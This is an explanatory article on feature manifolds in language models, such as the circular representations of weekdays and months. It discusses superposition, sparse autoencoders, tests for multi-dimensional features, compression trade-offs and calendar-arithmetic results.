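# Feature manifolds: whether geometric shapes give a compact description of what language models represent

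## Activations, features and curved shapes

A feature manifold is a curve, circle or surface among the internal vectors of a neural network, on which position encodes the value of a concept, such as the day of the week or the year of an event. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks in terms of their internal parts, have found such shapes in several language models. The field's standard tools describe a model as a list of separate features, which runs to millions of entries for a large model. If one circle could replace seven or twelve of these features, and one curve could replace a hundred, the description would be shorter, perhaps short enough for a person to follow.

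### Vectors inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In a transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, each layer has two parts: an attention part that brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the running total for one token at one layer. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and several thousand in larger models.

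The lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) give a small example of such an update. In the example, the text so far contains the name Michael Jordan. One set of weights in the MLP measures how far the activation points in a "Michael" direction and in a "Jordan" direction. If both values are high, a second set of weights adds a "plays basketball" vector, which later layers can use to predict the next word.

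The example takes for granted that a concept corresponds to a direction. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form it treats an activation as a sum

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + a_3\mathbf{d}_3 + \cdots$$

in which each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the fixed direction of one feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is French"), each $a_i$ is the strength of that feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token. The classic illustration comes from word vectors. Take the vector for King, subtract Man, add Woman, and the result lands close to the vector for Queen.

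Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that every feature is a single direction. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that when two are present their vectors add, and when one is present more strongly its vector gets longer. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. A curved shape contradicts the first claim but can still be consistent with the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the first claim, that all features are clean and separate directions, almost certainly false for transformers. Even so, single directions for sentiment, truthfulness or refusal predict a model's behaviour well, and shifting activations along them changes it.

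A model has far more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions. Superposition is a proposed solution in which the directions for different features overlap a little instead of being perpendicular. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions 120 degrees apart, for features A, B and C. If only A is present, a reading along A gives 1 and readings along B and C give −½ each. Ignoring the negative readings recovers the right answer. If all three features are present at equal strength, however, their vectors sum to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once. In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller than in a plane, and the number of directions can far exceed the number of dimensions.

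### The long list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers train it on a large stock of activations from one place in the model. It learns a dictionary of directions, many more than the activation has dimensions, and for each activation it computes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_0 + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

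The first formula gives the strength of dictionary entry $i$, with negative values set to zero as in the example of the plane. The second rebuilds the activation from the active entries. Training penalises both the gap between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the total strength of the entries, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Each activation is then described by a short list of dictionary features and their strengths.

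Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals. Many entries made sense to a human reader. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to brain science or transit infrastructure. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

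The description is short for a single token but long for the whole model. Reading ten million entries at one second each would take almost four months without sleep, and the reader would still not know how the entries interact. The list is also incomplete. Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million features had entries for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while the model could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. From this he guessed that the true number of features was at least a hundred times larger, or more than a billion.

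Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that finding every feature and labelling it perfectly would still not fully explain a model, because it also matters where each feature's direction points relative to the others. A table of all the directions would be no easier to understand than the model's own weights. Ten million directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions come to 40 billion numbers, more than many whole language models contain. The overlaps between directions follow meaning. For example, the directions for the days of the week lie on a circle, in order. The superposition hypothesis does not explain this, because it treats the overlaps as a side effect of crowding.

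### One shape with a coordinate

That circle is the standard picture of the proposed remedy. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Number the days from Monday, $k = 0$, to Sunday, $k = 6$. On an ideal circle the weekday part of the activation would be

$$\mathbf{x}_k = \mathbf{c} + r\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)\mathbf{u} + r\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)\mathbf{v},$$

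where $\mathbf{c}$ is the centre, $r$ the radius, and $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ two perpendicular directions of length one. Seven separate entries have become one shape and one coordinate, the angle. The formula also carries facts that a list of seven labels leaves out: Sunday is next to Monday, and the step from Monday to Thursday is the same turn as the step from Friday to Monday.

With seven days the saving is modest. It could be larger for concepts with many values, and larger still where the dictionary entries obscure what they have in common. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the far end. An SAE needed 23 dictionary features to rebuild this curve. Their labels included words beginning with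 "Hor", the word "correlation", Norwegian names, and geometry problems about triangles. Each label fits a point or a stretch of the curve, which researchers call tiling, and someone reading all 23 would be unlikely to guess that the curve represents rhyme. This is a single example that Goodfire chose to make its case, but it shows how one curve could be a simpler description than many separate features.

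In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) study how one of Anthropic's models tracks its position in a line of text. They argue that dictionary features split a model into many small pieces and interactions, which makes it harder to understand, and they call this added difficulty a "complexity tax". The difficulty is reduced when researchers can specify the shape and its coordinate. They add that this takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard for concepts without an obvious coordinate.

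*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that a model whose weights fill terabytes probably has no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, since a model that could be explained in a paragraph would not need to be so large. It adds that compression throws away the rare cases in which risks often arise. This is a strong objection to a one-page account of a whole model, but a weaker one to replacing a hundred entries with a curve where the entries really do follow one, because the curve takes few words to describe and loses little detail. All work on feature manifolds faces the open question of how much of a model consists of such regularities, and so whether shapes can replace the long lists or only a few parts of them, such as calendars and counts.

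### What "manifold" and "dimension" mean here

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines a manifold by first treating a concept as a space of values. Time is a line, the cycle of the year is a loop, and location on a map is a plane. The definition then assigns each value a point in activation space, so that different values get different points and a small change in value moves the point only slightly. The manifold is the set of these points. A line of values gives a curve, a loop gives a closed curve, and a rectangle gives a sheet.

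Two numbers describe such a shape. Its intrinsic dimension is how many coordinates locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is how many dimensions of activation space it occupies. A flat circle has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two. A coiled spring also needs only one coordinate but occupies three dimensions, and a curve that twists further occupies more. Both numbers are different from the number of entries in the activation vector, a distinction that *One-dimensional vs multi-dimensional features* aims to explain to newcomers. An ideal weekday circle in GPT-2 Small has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 2, while the activation vector has 768 entries.

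An activation can combine several shapes, just as it can combine several directions. In Modell's formulation, the activation is a sum of one point from each concept's manifold, plus a remainder for everything else. For a sentence about a Tuesday in Paris, the sum might include a point on the weekday circle and a point on a map of places. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every shape is a straight ray. Distinguishing one multidimensional feature from two ordinary features side by side requires a stricter definition.

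Researchers use "manifold" loosely. In a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues say they use the word partly by convention and partly in hope. They mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they leave open whether these meet the mathematical definition. Weekdays, for example, have only seven values, though Olah suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of a real continuum. Other researchers use "manifold" for the whole cloud of a model's activations, and their results don't show whether weekdays form a circle. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way and reports that the cloud has an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 22 in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

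### Seeing a shape and showing that the model uses it

Most of the published pictures come from principal component analysis (PCA). Given a set of vectors, PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three directions gives a simplified view of a space with thousands of dimensions. This view can leave out distinctions that other methods detect. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), PCA plots did not separate four kinds of statement into four clusters, although a classifier could read the model's own judgement of whether a statement was coherent with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. PCA can also produce shapes that are not in the data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom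 oscillations", wave patterns that appear in PCA when the data contain no waves but vary smoothly over time or space. Two waves plotted against each other can trace a neat curve, so a neat curve in a PCA plot may be an artifact of the method.

A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a concept's value from activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in a readable form. Its success may reveal little about the shape of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues used a linear fit to predict the number of characters so far in a line of text with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but found that the count lies on a twisting curve. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may have detected only something correlated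 with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that later layers may not use what the probe detects.

Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what it uses. Ablation removes part of an activation, for instance by setting its component in the plane of the circle to zero, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The result must be interpreted carefully because, under superposition, the same plane may carry parts of other features, and losing those may be what worsens the predictions.

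Patching, which is more specific, replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input. If a prompt mentions Tuesday and a researcher swaps in the weekday component from a prompt about Friday, a model that uses that component should answer as if the prompt had mentioned Friday. If the answer stays the same, the model is getting the day from somewhere else.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activation to see how the output changes. The vector is usually a difference between two averages, such as the average activation over true statements minus the average over similar false ones. With a curved shape, one can instead move the activation along the curve in small steps, and the results can be very different. Goodfire trained a small image model on a simulated car in a valley and found that the model's vectors for the car's position formed a curve. Moving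 along the curve made the car in the predicted image roll smoothly up and down the hill, while moving in a straight line between two points on it garbled the image or made the car jump. In the language model Llama 2-7b, Modell influenced the release years that the model gave for songs, films and books by moving activations along a curve for time.

Some shapes fail such tests. Engels and colleagues cite work by Hanna and others, who found that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape in GPT-2 but that this shape plays no causal part in the model's answers. Researchers can also infer the wrong procedure from a shape that the model does use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months, although their circular shape might suggest that the model adds by moving around the circle.

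## When several dimensions make one feature, and what a shape saves

A weekday circle lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions are enough to describe every point on it. If those directions could fairly be treated as two separate one-dimensional features, describing the circle as a shape would add nothing. Engels and colleagues define when such a split is fair.

### Independent parts and parts that never occur together

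In their definition, a feature of $d$ dimensions assigns $d$ numbers to every input on which it is active. Over a large body of text, these vectors form a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud divides its coordinates into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, that meet one of two conditions. One is statistical independence,

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}),$$

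which makes the feature separable. The other is that the cloud is a mixture,

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}),$$

in which a share $w$ of the points has $\mathbf{b}$ at exactly zero (the meaning of $\delta$ here) and the remaining points lie elsewhere. The typical mixture is a pair of features that are never active together. If no rotation and shift achieves either kind of split, the feature is irreducible and counts as one feature of several dimensions.

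The definition allows rotations because the choice of axes for a cloud of points is arbitrary. In a normal (bell-shaped) cloud stretched along a diagonal, the two coordinates are correlated, but rotating the cloud until its long side is horizontal makes them independent. Every normal cloud has such a rotation, so every normal cloud is reducible.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

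$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates reveals about the other. For a cloud in a plane, they try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and keep the lowest value. A value near zero means that the cloud is probably two independent features. The ε-mixture index is

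$$M_\varepsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\ \Pr\!\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\right).$$

In a plane, this amounts to laying a narrow straight band across the cloud where it covers the most points and reporting the share it covers. A high share suggests a mixture. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from that line.

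Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. If places were spread evenly over a rectangular map, knowing a place's latitude would not help predict its longitude, so the separability index would be zero. The mixture index alone would not detect the split, because the best band would cover only about 11% of the places.

Their example of a mixture is a one-hot list of dog breeds, in which each breed has its own perpendicular direction and exactly one is active at a time. If there are seven equally common breeds, poodles have a value of 1 along the poodle direction and the other six breeds have a value of 0, so a band around zero covers 86% of the examples. The list counts as seven features, even if it can be drawn as a neat shape.

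On a circle, neither split works. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one. This holds after any rotation, so the mutual information is high at every angle. The band that covers the most points lies along the edge, where the circle curves back on itself, and covers about 22% of them. For seven weekdays spaced equally around the circle, the figure is 29%, because a band can cover two of the seven days, but this is still far below the 86% for dog breeds. Neither index tests specifically for a circle, since a triangle or a spiral could also pass. Engels and colleagues identified the circles by looking at PCA plots.

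Whether latitude and longitude form one feature or two depends on how a particular model represents them. In Llama 2-7b, Modell found directions along which the readings were concentrated on single U.S. states. The sum of a latitude part and a longitude part can't produce such a reading, because a direction that responds to Colorado's latitudes and longitudes would also respond, more weakly, to places due east or due north of it. Location in that model therefore looks more like one two-dimensional feature, even if the two coordinates are nearly independent on the map.

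Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. In an appendix, they consider an alternative based on interventions, in which a set of directions represents the weekday if swapping that part of the activation between two prompts always swaps the answers. They don't use it as their main definition because it requires a fixed set of prompts, so it can't be used to search for features nobody has thought of.

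### From sums of directions to sums of shapes

With irreducible features as the units, Engels and colleagues restate superposition. Their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis is that an activation has the form

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i \mathbf{V}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i(\mathbf{t}),$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i(\mathbf{t})$ is the short list of coordinates of feature $i$ on the text $\mathbf{t}$, and the columns of the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ are the directions that carry those coordinates. Nearly all the features are zero on any given text, and the subspaces of different features are almost perpendicular. If every $\mathbf{V}_i$ has a single column, this is the familiar sum of directions. Since any feature of several dimensions can be rewritten as several one-dimensional ones, the new hypothesis doesn't admit any activation that the old one ruled out. It is stricter, because it also says which directions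 belong together.

Features of several dimensions take up more room. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of features of up to $D$ dimensions that fit into an activation of width $d$ with overlaps of at most $\delta$ is at least of the order

$$\tfrac{1}{D}\,e^{\,C\delta^2 d/D^2},$$

with $C$ a constant. The number still grows exponentially with the width, but six-dimensional features divide the exponent by 36. Their upper limit is far higher, so the true cost is unknown. If it is close to the lower limit, training should strongly favour shapes that occupy few dimensions, which is what anyone hoping for short descriptions would want.

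A matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ picks out a flat subspace but doesn't specify where in it the points lie. The "additive mixture of manifolds" of Bhalla and colleagues supplies this. Like Modell's formulation, it treats an activation as a sum of points on shapes, and it describes each shape as

$$\mathbf{m}_i(\theta) = \mathbf{b}_i + \mathbf{V}_i\,\boldsymbol{\gamma}_i(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the coordinate on the shape, such as the angle for a weekday, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_i$ traces the shape inside its subspace, and $\mathbf{b}_i$ shifts it into position. For an ideal weekday circle of radius $r$, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\theta)$ is $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$. Bhalla and colleagues use this model to prove results and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

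Chris Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, adds a constraint on the shapes. Linearity means that a feature's strength changes only the length of its vector, so each point on the shape lies on a ray from zero, and the whole shape shrinks towards zero as the feature weakens. A change of meaning changes the vector's angle. The weekday, month and year clusters that Engels and colleagues found fit this description, because the direction of greatest variance usually tracks intensity, which makes the full structure closer to a cone than a circle.

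Olah also observes that a shape of this kind is equivalent to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray, with none privileged, so describing it as many directions is also valid. Someone who wants to steer a model towards Tuesday needs only the Tuesday ray. The shape is the more natural description when the points between the named values also mean something.

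A thought experiment by Jake Mendel, who wrote the Apollo Research essay on feature geometry, shows why a list of features must also describe how they are arranged. Suppose you tell a friend what every feature means and which features are active on each text, and let the friend choose any set of nearly perpendicular directions. The friend can build an activation space in which the right features are active on every text, but the days of the week will be in no particular order, so any later layer that depends on their order will fail.

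Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show mathematically how much freedom the linear hypothesis leaves in how features are arranged. They distinguish the direction that writes a feature into the activation from the direction that reads it out. Reading "cat" accurately requires its reading direction to be nearly perpendicular to the writing direction for "happy", but the two writing directions may overlap strongly. The hypothesis therefore allows the weekdays to lie on a circle but doesn't require it, so a description based on the hypothesis has to give their arrangement separately.

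It is unclear how much geometric arrangement there is to describe. Mendel suspects a streetlight effect, in which researchers found the weekday circle because it is flat and easy to plot, and because earlier work on small networks trained on modular arithmetic had led them to look for circles. Similar structure in more dimensions could be common but unnoticed. That possibility is a good reason to search, though it isn't evidence of what a search would find. Mendel also thinks it plausible that there is no general theory of the arrangement, only a separate explanation for each shape, such as a circle or a tetrahedron. Shapes would then shorten the description only in the cases that someone has worked out.

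### Counting the numbers

A rough calculation shows that a shape can take fewer numbers to store than separate vectors. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, as in Mistral 7B, seven separate weekday vectors take 7 × 4,096 numbers. A circle takes three vectors (a centre and two axes) plus two coordinates for each day. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues measured a larger family of 150 average activations, one for each number of characters so far in a line. These lie mostly along six axes, and ten dictionary features follow the character count. Haiku's activations may have a different length, so the figures are only an illustration.

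| Family | Separate vectors | Centre, axes and coordinates | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weekdays | 28,672 | 12,302 | not counted |
| 150 character counts | 614,400 | 29,572 | 40,960 |

For the character counts, storing the centre and axes takes about a twentieth as many numbers as storing 150 separate vectors. The sparse autoencoder already achieves most of this compression, so replacing its ten dictionary directions with the centre and axes saves only about 28%, or slightly more if one would also have to store the strengths of the dictionary features at each count.

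Nearly all of the saving also comes from the flat subspace rather than the curve inside it. A perfect formula for the curve could eliminate at most the 900 coordinates, about 3% of the 29,572 numbers. The weekdays would still take 12,302 numbers if they were scattered at random over the plane. A subspace saves nothing for the dog breeds, because seven perpendicular directions of equal length form the corners of a six-dimensional solid, and its centre and six axes already take 28,672 numbers, as many as the seven directions themselves.

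The curve adds an order and a coordinate. It places a count of 42 characters between 41 and 43, and it lets a researcher predict the vector for an unmeasured count. These gains in understanding barely show up in a tally of stored numbers.

The shorter description also loses some information, because the six axes keep only 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the weekdays and months of Mistral 7B in three dimensions instead of two, and found that the apparent circles also curve through the third. Adding a third axis increases the weekday description to 16,405 numbers and reduces the saving from 57% to 43%. Olah warns against treating such small components as noise, because they may keep neighbouring values far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

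Storage is a one-off cost, and a description also has to cover each token. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an explanation as a message: the sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for every token, the active entries and their strengths. With $L_0$ active entries out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, a token costs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

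bits. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on a token, and 7 bits for each strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. The raw activation takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. The comparison slightly flatters the autoencoder, which loses 7% of the variance.

The same formula gives a rough figure for the character counts. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million entries, so naming an entry takes about 23 bits, and about two of the ten count features are active at a time. With 7 bits for the strength of each, they take about 60 bits per token. A single curve, chosen from an equally long list of shapes, would need 23 bits for its name, 7 for one of the 150 counts and 7 for the strength, or 37 in all. That reduction is useful, but hardly enough to make an unreadable description readable.

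A shape could save more in describing how features interact. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, so an explanation is only usable if people can understand the features separately. Features that follow one curve are hard to understand separately, because each covers a single stretch and a computation on the whole curve involves all of them.

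Breaking a line of text at the right place involves such a computation. The model has to compare the number of characters so far, $i$, with the line width, $k$. A table with one entry for every combination of 150 counts and 150 widths has 22,500 entries. Suppose instead that both quantities lie on matching circles, with the same small angle $\alpha$ for each character, so that all the values fit on one turn:

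$$\mathbf{u}(i) = (\cos\alpha i,\ \sin\alpha i).$$

Rotating the count by the angle $\alpha s$ turns $\mathbf{u}(i)$ into $\mathbf{u}(i+s)$. Its dot product with the vector for the line width is then

$$\mathbf{u}(k)\cdot\mathbf{u}(i+s) = \cos\big(\alpha(k-i-s)\big),$$

which is largest when $k = i + s$, that is, when exactly $s$ characters remain. A single rotation detects this for every line width, and one angle has replaced the table.

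Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works along these lines. It rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, whatever the width is. Unlike the circle, these curves twist through about six dimensions, so the rotation is a matrix rather than an angle. The model also needs several heads with different offsets to get a precise result. Saying that the model rotates one curve and compares it with the other is still far shorter than listing how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. But this description is correct only if the model actually performs the rotation, and Llama does not rotate its circle of months.

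### Five tests for a proposed shape

A shape that looks convincing in a plot can still be a poor description of a model. Five questions help to tell the difference.

1. Does the shape fit? Most plots show one average activation for each value of the concept. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a neat line of averages is necessary but not sufficient, since the individual tokens may be scattered widely around it or fall into several separate clumps.

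2. Is it more than chance or the method would produce? Seven points can stand around a circle in 360 different orders (counting rotations and mirror images as the same), so weekdays in calendar order are unlikely to be luck. A ring without a meaningful order is weaker evidence and calls for a baseline. *Context Is King* (2026) provides one for rings and trees that the researchers imposed on arbitrary words through the prompt. It uses persistent homology, a technique that links points at ever greater distances and records how long each hole stays open. In Gemma-31B, the main hole in the ring lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points of the same number and dimension. For the tree, the figure was only 2.0.

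3. Are the in-between points meaningful? A point halfway between the vectors for 41 and 43 characters should stand for 42. A point halfway between poodle and beagle need not stand for anything, and a smooth curve through such points would be the researcher's own addition. One can look for texts whose activations fall between the named values, or move an activation there and see how the model responds.

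4. Does the model compute with it? A shape can be real, ordered and well fitted without serving any purpose. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and prove that this regularity is enough to put the months on a circle in word-embedding models. A good fit may therefore reflect the statistics of the training text and nothing more. Patching and steering can show whether later layers rely on the shape.

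5. Can a method find it without knowing the concept? Modell's curve for time required the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. Such a method can only find shapes for concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces its list without labels. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a search without labels in one layer of Qwen 3.5. Most of the units it learned involved very few dimensions, and a long tail of them had more complicated shapes. If other layers and models are similar, shapes could replace the entries in that tail, while much of the list would remain a list of single directions.

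## The circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with a method that doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. They grouped the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that point in similar directions, then plotted what each group contributes to the model's activations. Researchers had seen such circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. As far as the team knew, nobody had found one that a large language model had learned from ordinary text.

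### From dictionary entries to a circle

The method relies on how an autoencoder represents a circle. If it has only two dictionary entries for the circle's plane, it must use both for every point. With more entries, it can spread them around the circle and activate only those near a given point, which the penalty on active entries encourages. Engels and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained autoencoders with two and with ten entries on an artificial circle. Since neighbouring entries point in similar directions, a circle should appear in the dictionary as a group of entries with high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

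The first step is therefore to sort the dictionary into clusters. For GPT-2 Small, the team took an existing dictionary of about 25,000 entries for layer 7 and divided it into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which uses the similarity between every pair of entries. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own dictionaries for layers 8, 16 and 24, each with 65,536 entries, too many for spectral clustering to be practical. Instead, they linked each entry to the two most similar entries, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. In layer 8, this produced roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 entries.

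A simplified case shows why the links can keep a whole circle in one cluster. Suppose the dictionary has one entry for each weekday, and the seven directions are evenly spaced in a plane. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.62 and they stay linked. Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.90, but they are still in the same cluster because Tuesday and Wednesday connect them. If the cutoff is too low, almost the whole dictionary merges into one cluster, and if it is too high, the weekday entries split into separate clusters. The weekday cluster in Mistral appeared over a fairly wide range of cutoffs between these extremes.

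The second step rebuilds the activations from one cluster at a time, using the autoencoder's usual sum but leaving out every entry outside the cluster. For the word "Tuesday" in a sentence about a dentist, the rebuilt activation keeps what the weekday entries contribute and drops anything about dentists. The method skips tokens on which no entry in the cluster is active.

The third step is to run PCA on the rebuilt vectors and plot the results. In GPT-2, three clusters stood out. One had the days of the week in order around a circle, another had the months, and a third had the years of the twentieth century. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly tracked how strongly the cluster was active. Mistral also had clusters for days and months, and related words appeared in them at their calendar positions. Tokens for "weekend" lay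 between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

The circle also appears without an autoencoder. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each weekday over a set of template sentences and found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, reasonably close to the 51.4 degrees of a regular heptagon.

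### How the circles scored and how rare they were

Engels and colleagues first found the three GPT-2 circles by eye, then checked whether their tests for irreducible features would also find them. For every cluster, they measured two indices in each plane formed by consecutive components, from 1 and 2 up to 4 and 5, and averaged each index across the planes. They then multiplied the separability index (how much one coordinate reveals about the other at the most favourable rotation) by one minus the mixture index (the share of points that fit in a narrow band). Out of 1,000 clusters, days ranked 9th on this score, years 15th and months 28th.

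In the plane where the weekday circle is clearest, the separability index was 0.95 bits, so one coordinate gives about as much information about the other as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The mixture index was 0.475, which is better than in typical clusters but well above the 0.29 it would be if seven equally common days lay at the corners of a perfect heptagon. Part of the gap may arise because some days appear more often than others in real text and because weak activations lie nearer the centre.

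The scores help narrow a search, but they don't identify meaningful shapes by themselves. Eight clusters scored higher than the weekdays, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. The ranking also depends on how one combines the indices. Under a second scheme, weekdays and years stayed near the top, at 8th and 12th, while months fell to 105th.

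These circles were rare. The team looked at plots for about 500 GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 Mistral clusters, and clear circles made up 0.6% of the GPT-2 clusters and 0.1% of the Mistral ones. One researcher thought that about a dozen of the GPT-2 clusters might have interesting structure, but several of these were simple scales or contrasts, such as numbers ordered by size, "up" against "down", or Republican against Democrat. An ordinary direction describes those well enough. If the three circular GPT-2 clusters were of average size, replacing them with circles would remove about 75 entries from a dictionary of 25,000.

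This counts only what one method found. Two-dimensional plots can miss shapes that need more dimensions, and the clustering may have split some shapes or mixed them with unrelated entries. Engels and colleagues list both possibilities, along with the simplest one, that there are few such features to find.

*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a second study of GPT-2, compares dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 entries to 98,304. The smallest had a single weekday entry, which responded to all seven days. The largest had ten weekday entries. Three responded to every day, and the other seven responded to one day each. A circle would therefore replace one entry or ten, depending on the size of the dictionary.

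The results for years were less clear. Only the largest dictionaries had more than a few entries for single years, and most entries covered a range of years or a pattern such as the beginnings and ends of decades. PCA produced an ordered shape for the twentieth century only when the entries for longer periods were included with those for single years. Other entries also fell in rough historical order by their angle on that plot, with Saddam Hussein before Barack Obama and Obama before Donald Trump. Automatic clustering recovered the group of year entries but missed the weekdays and the months, which Engels and colleagues had found as circles in both of their models.

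### Two days from Monday

Engels and colleagues next looked for a task in which a model might use its circles, and chose calendar arithmetic. Their prompts included "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", each after a short sentence introducing the arithmetic. There were 49 prompts for weekdays, combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, and 144 for months, combining twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

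| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Same answer every time | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the clearest circles, including one for years, but does no better at calendar arithmetic than if it always gave the same answer. A model can evidently represent the weekdays as a circle without being able to count forward through them. Llama and Mistral can do much of the calendar arithmetic, but both fail when the same kind of sum is written in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

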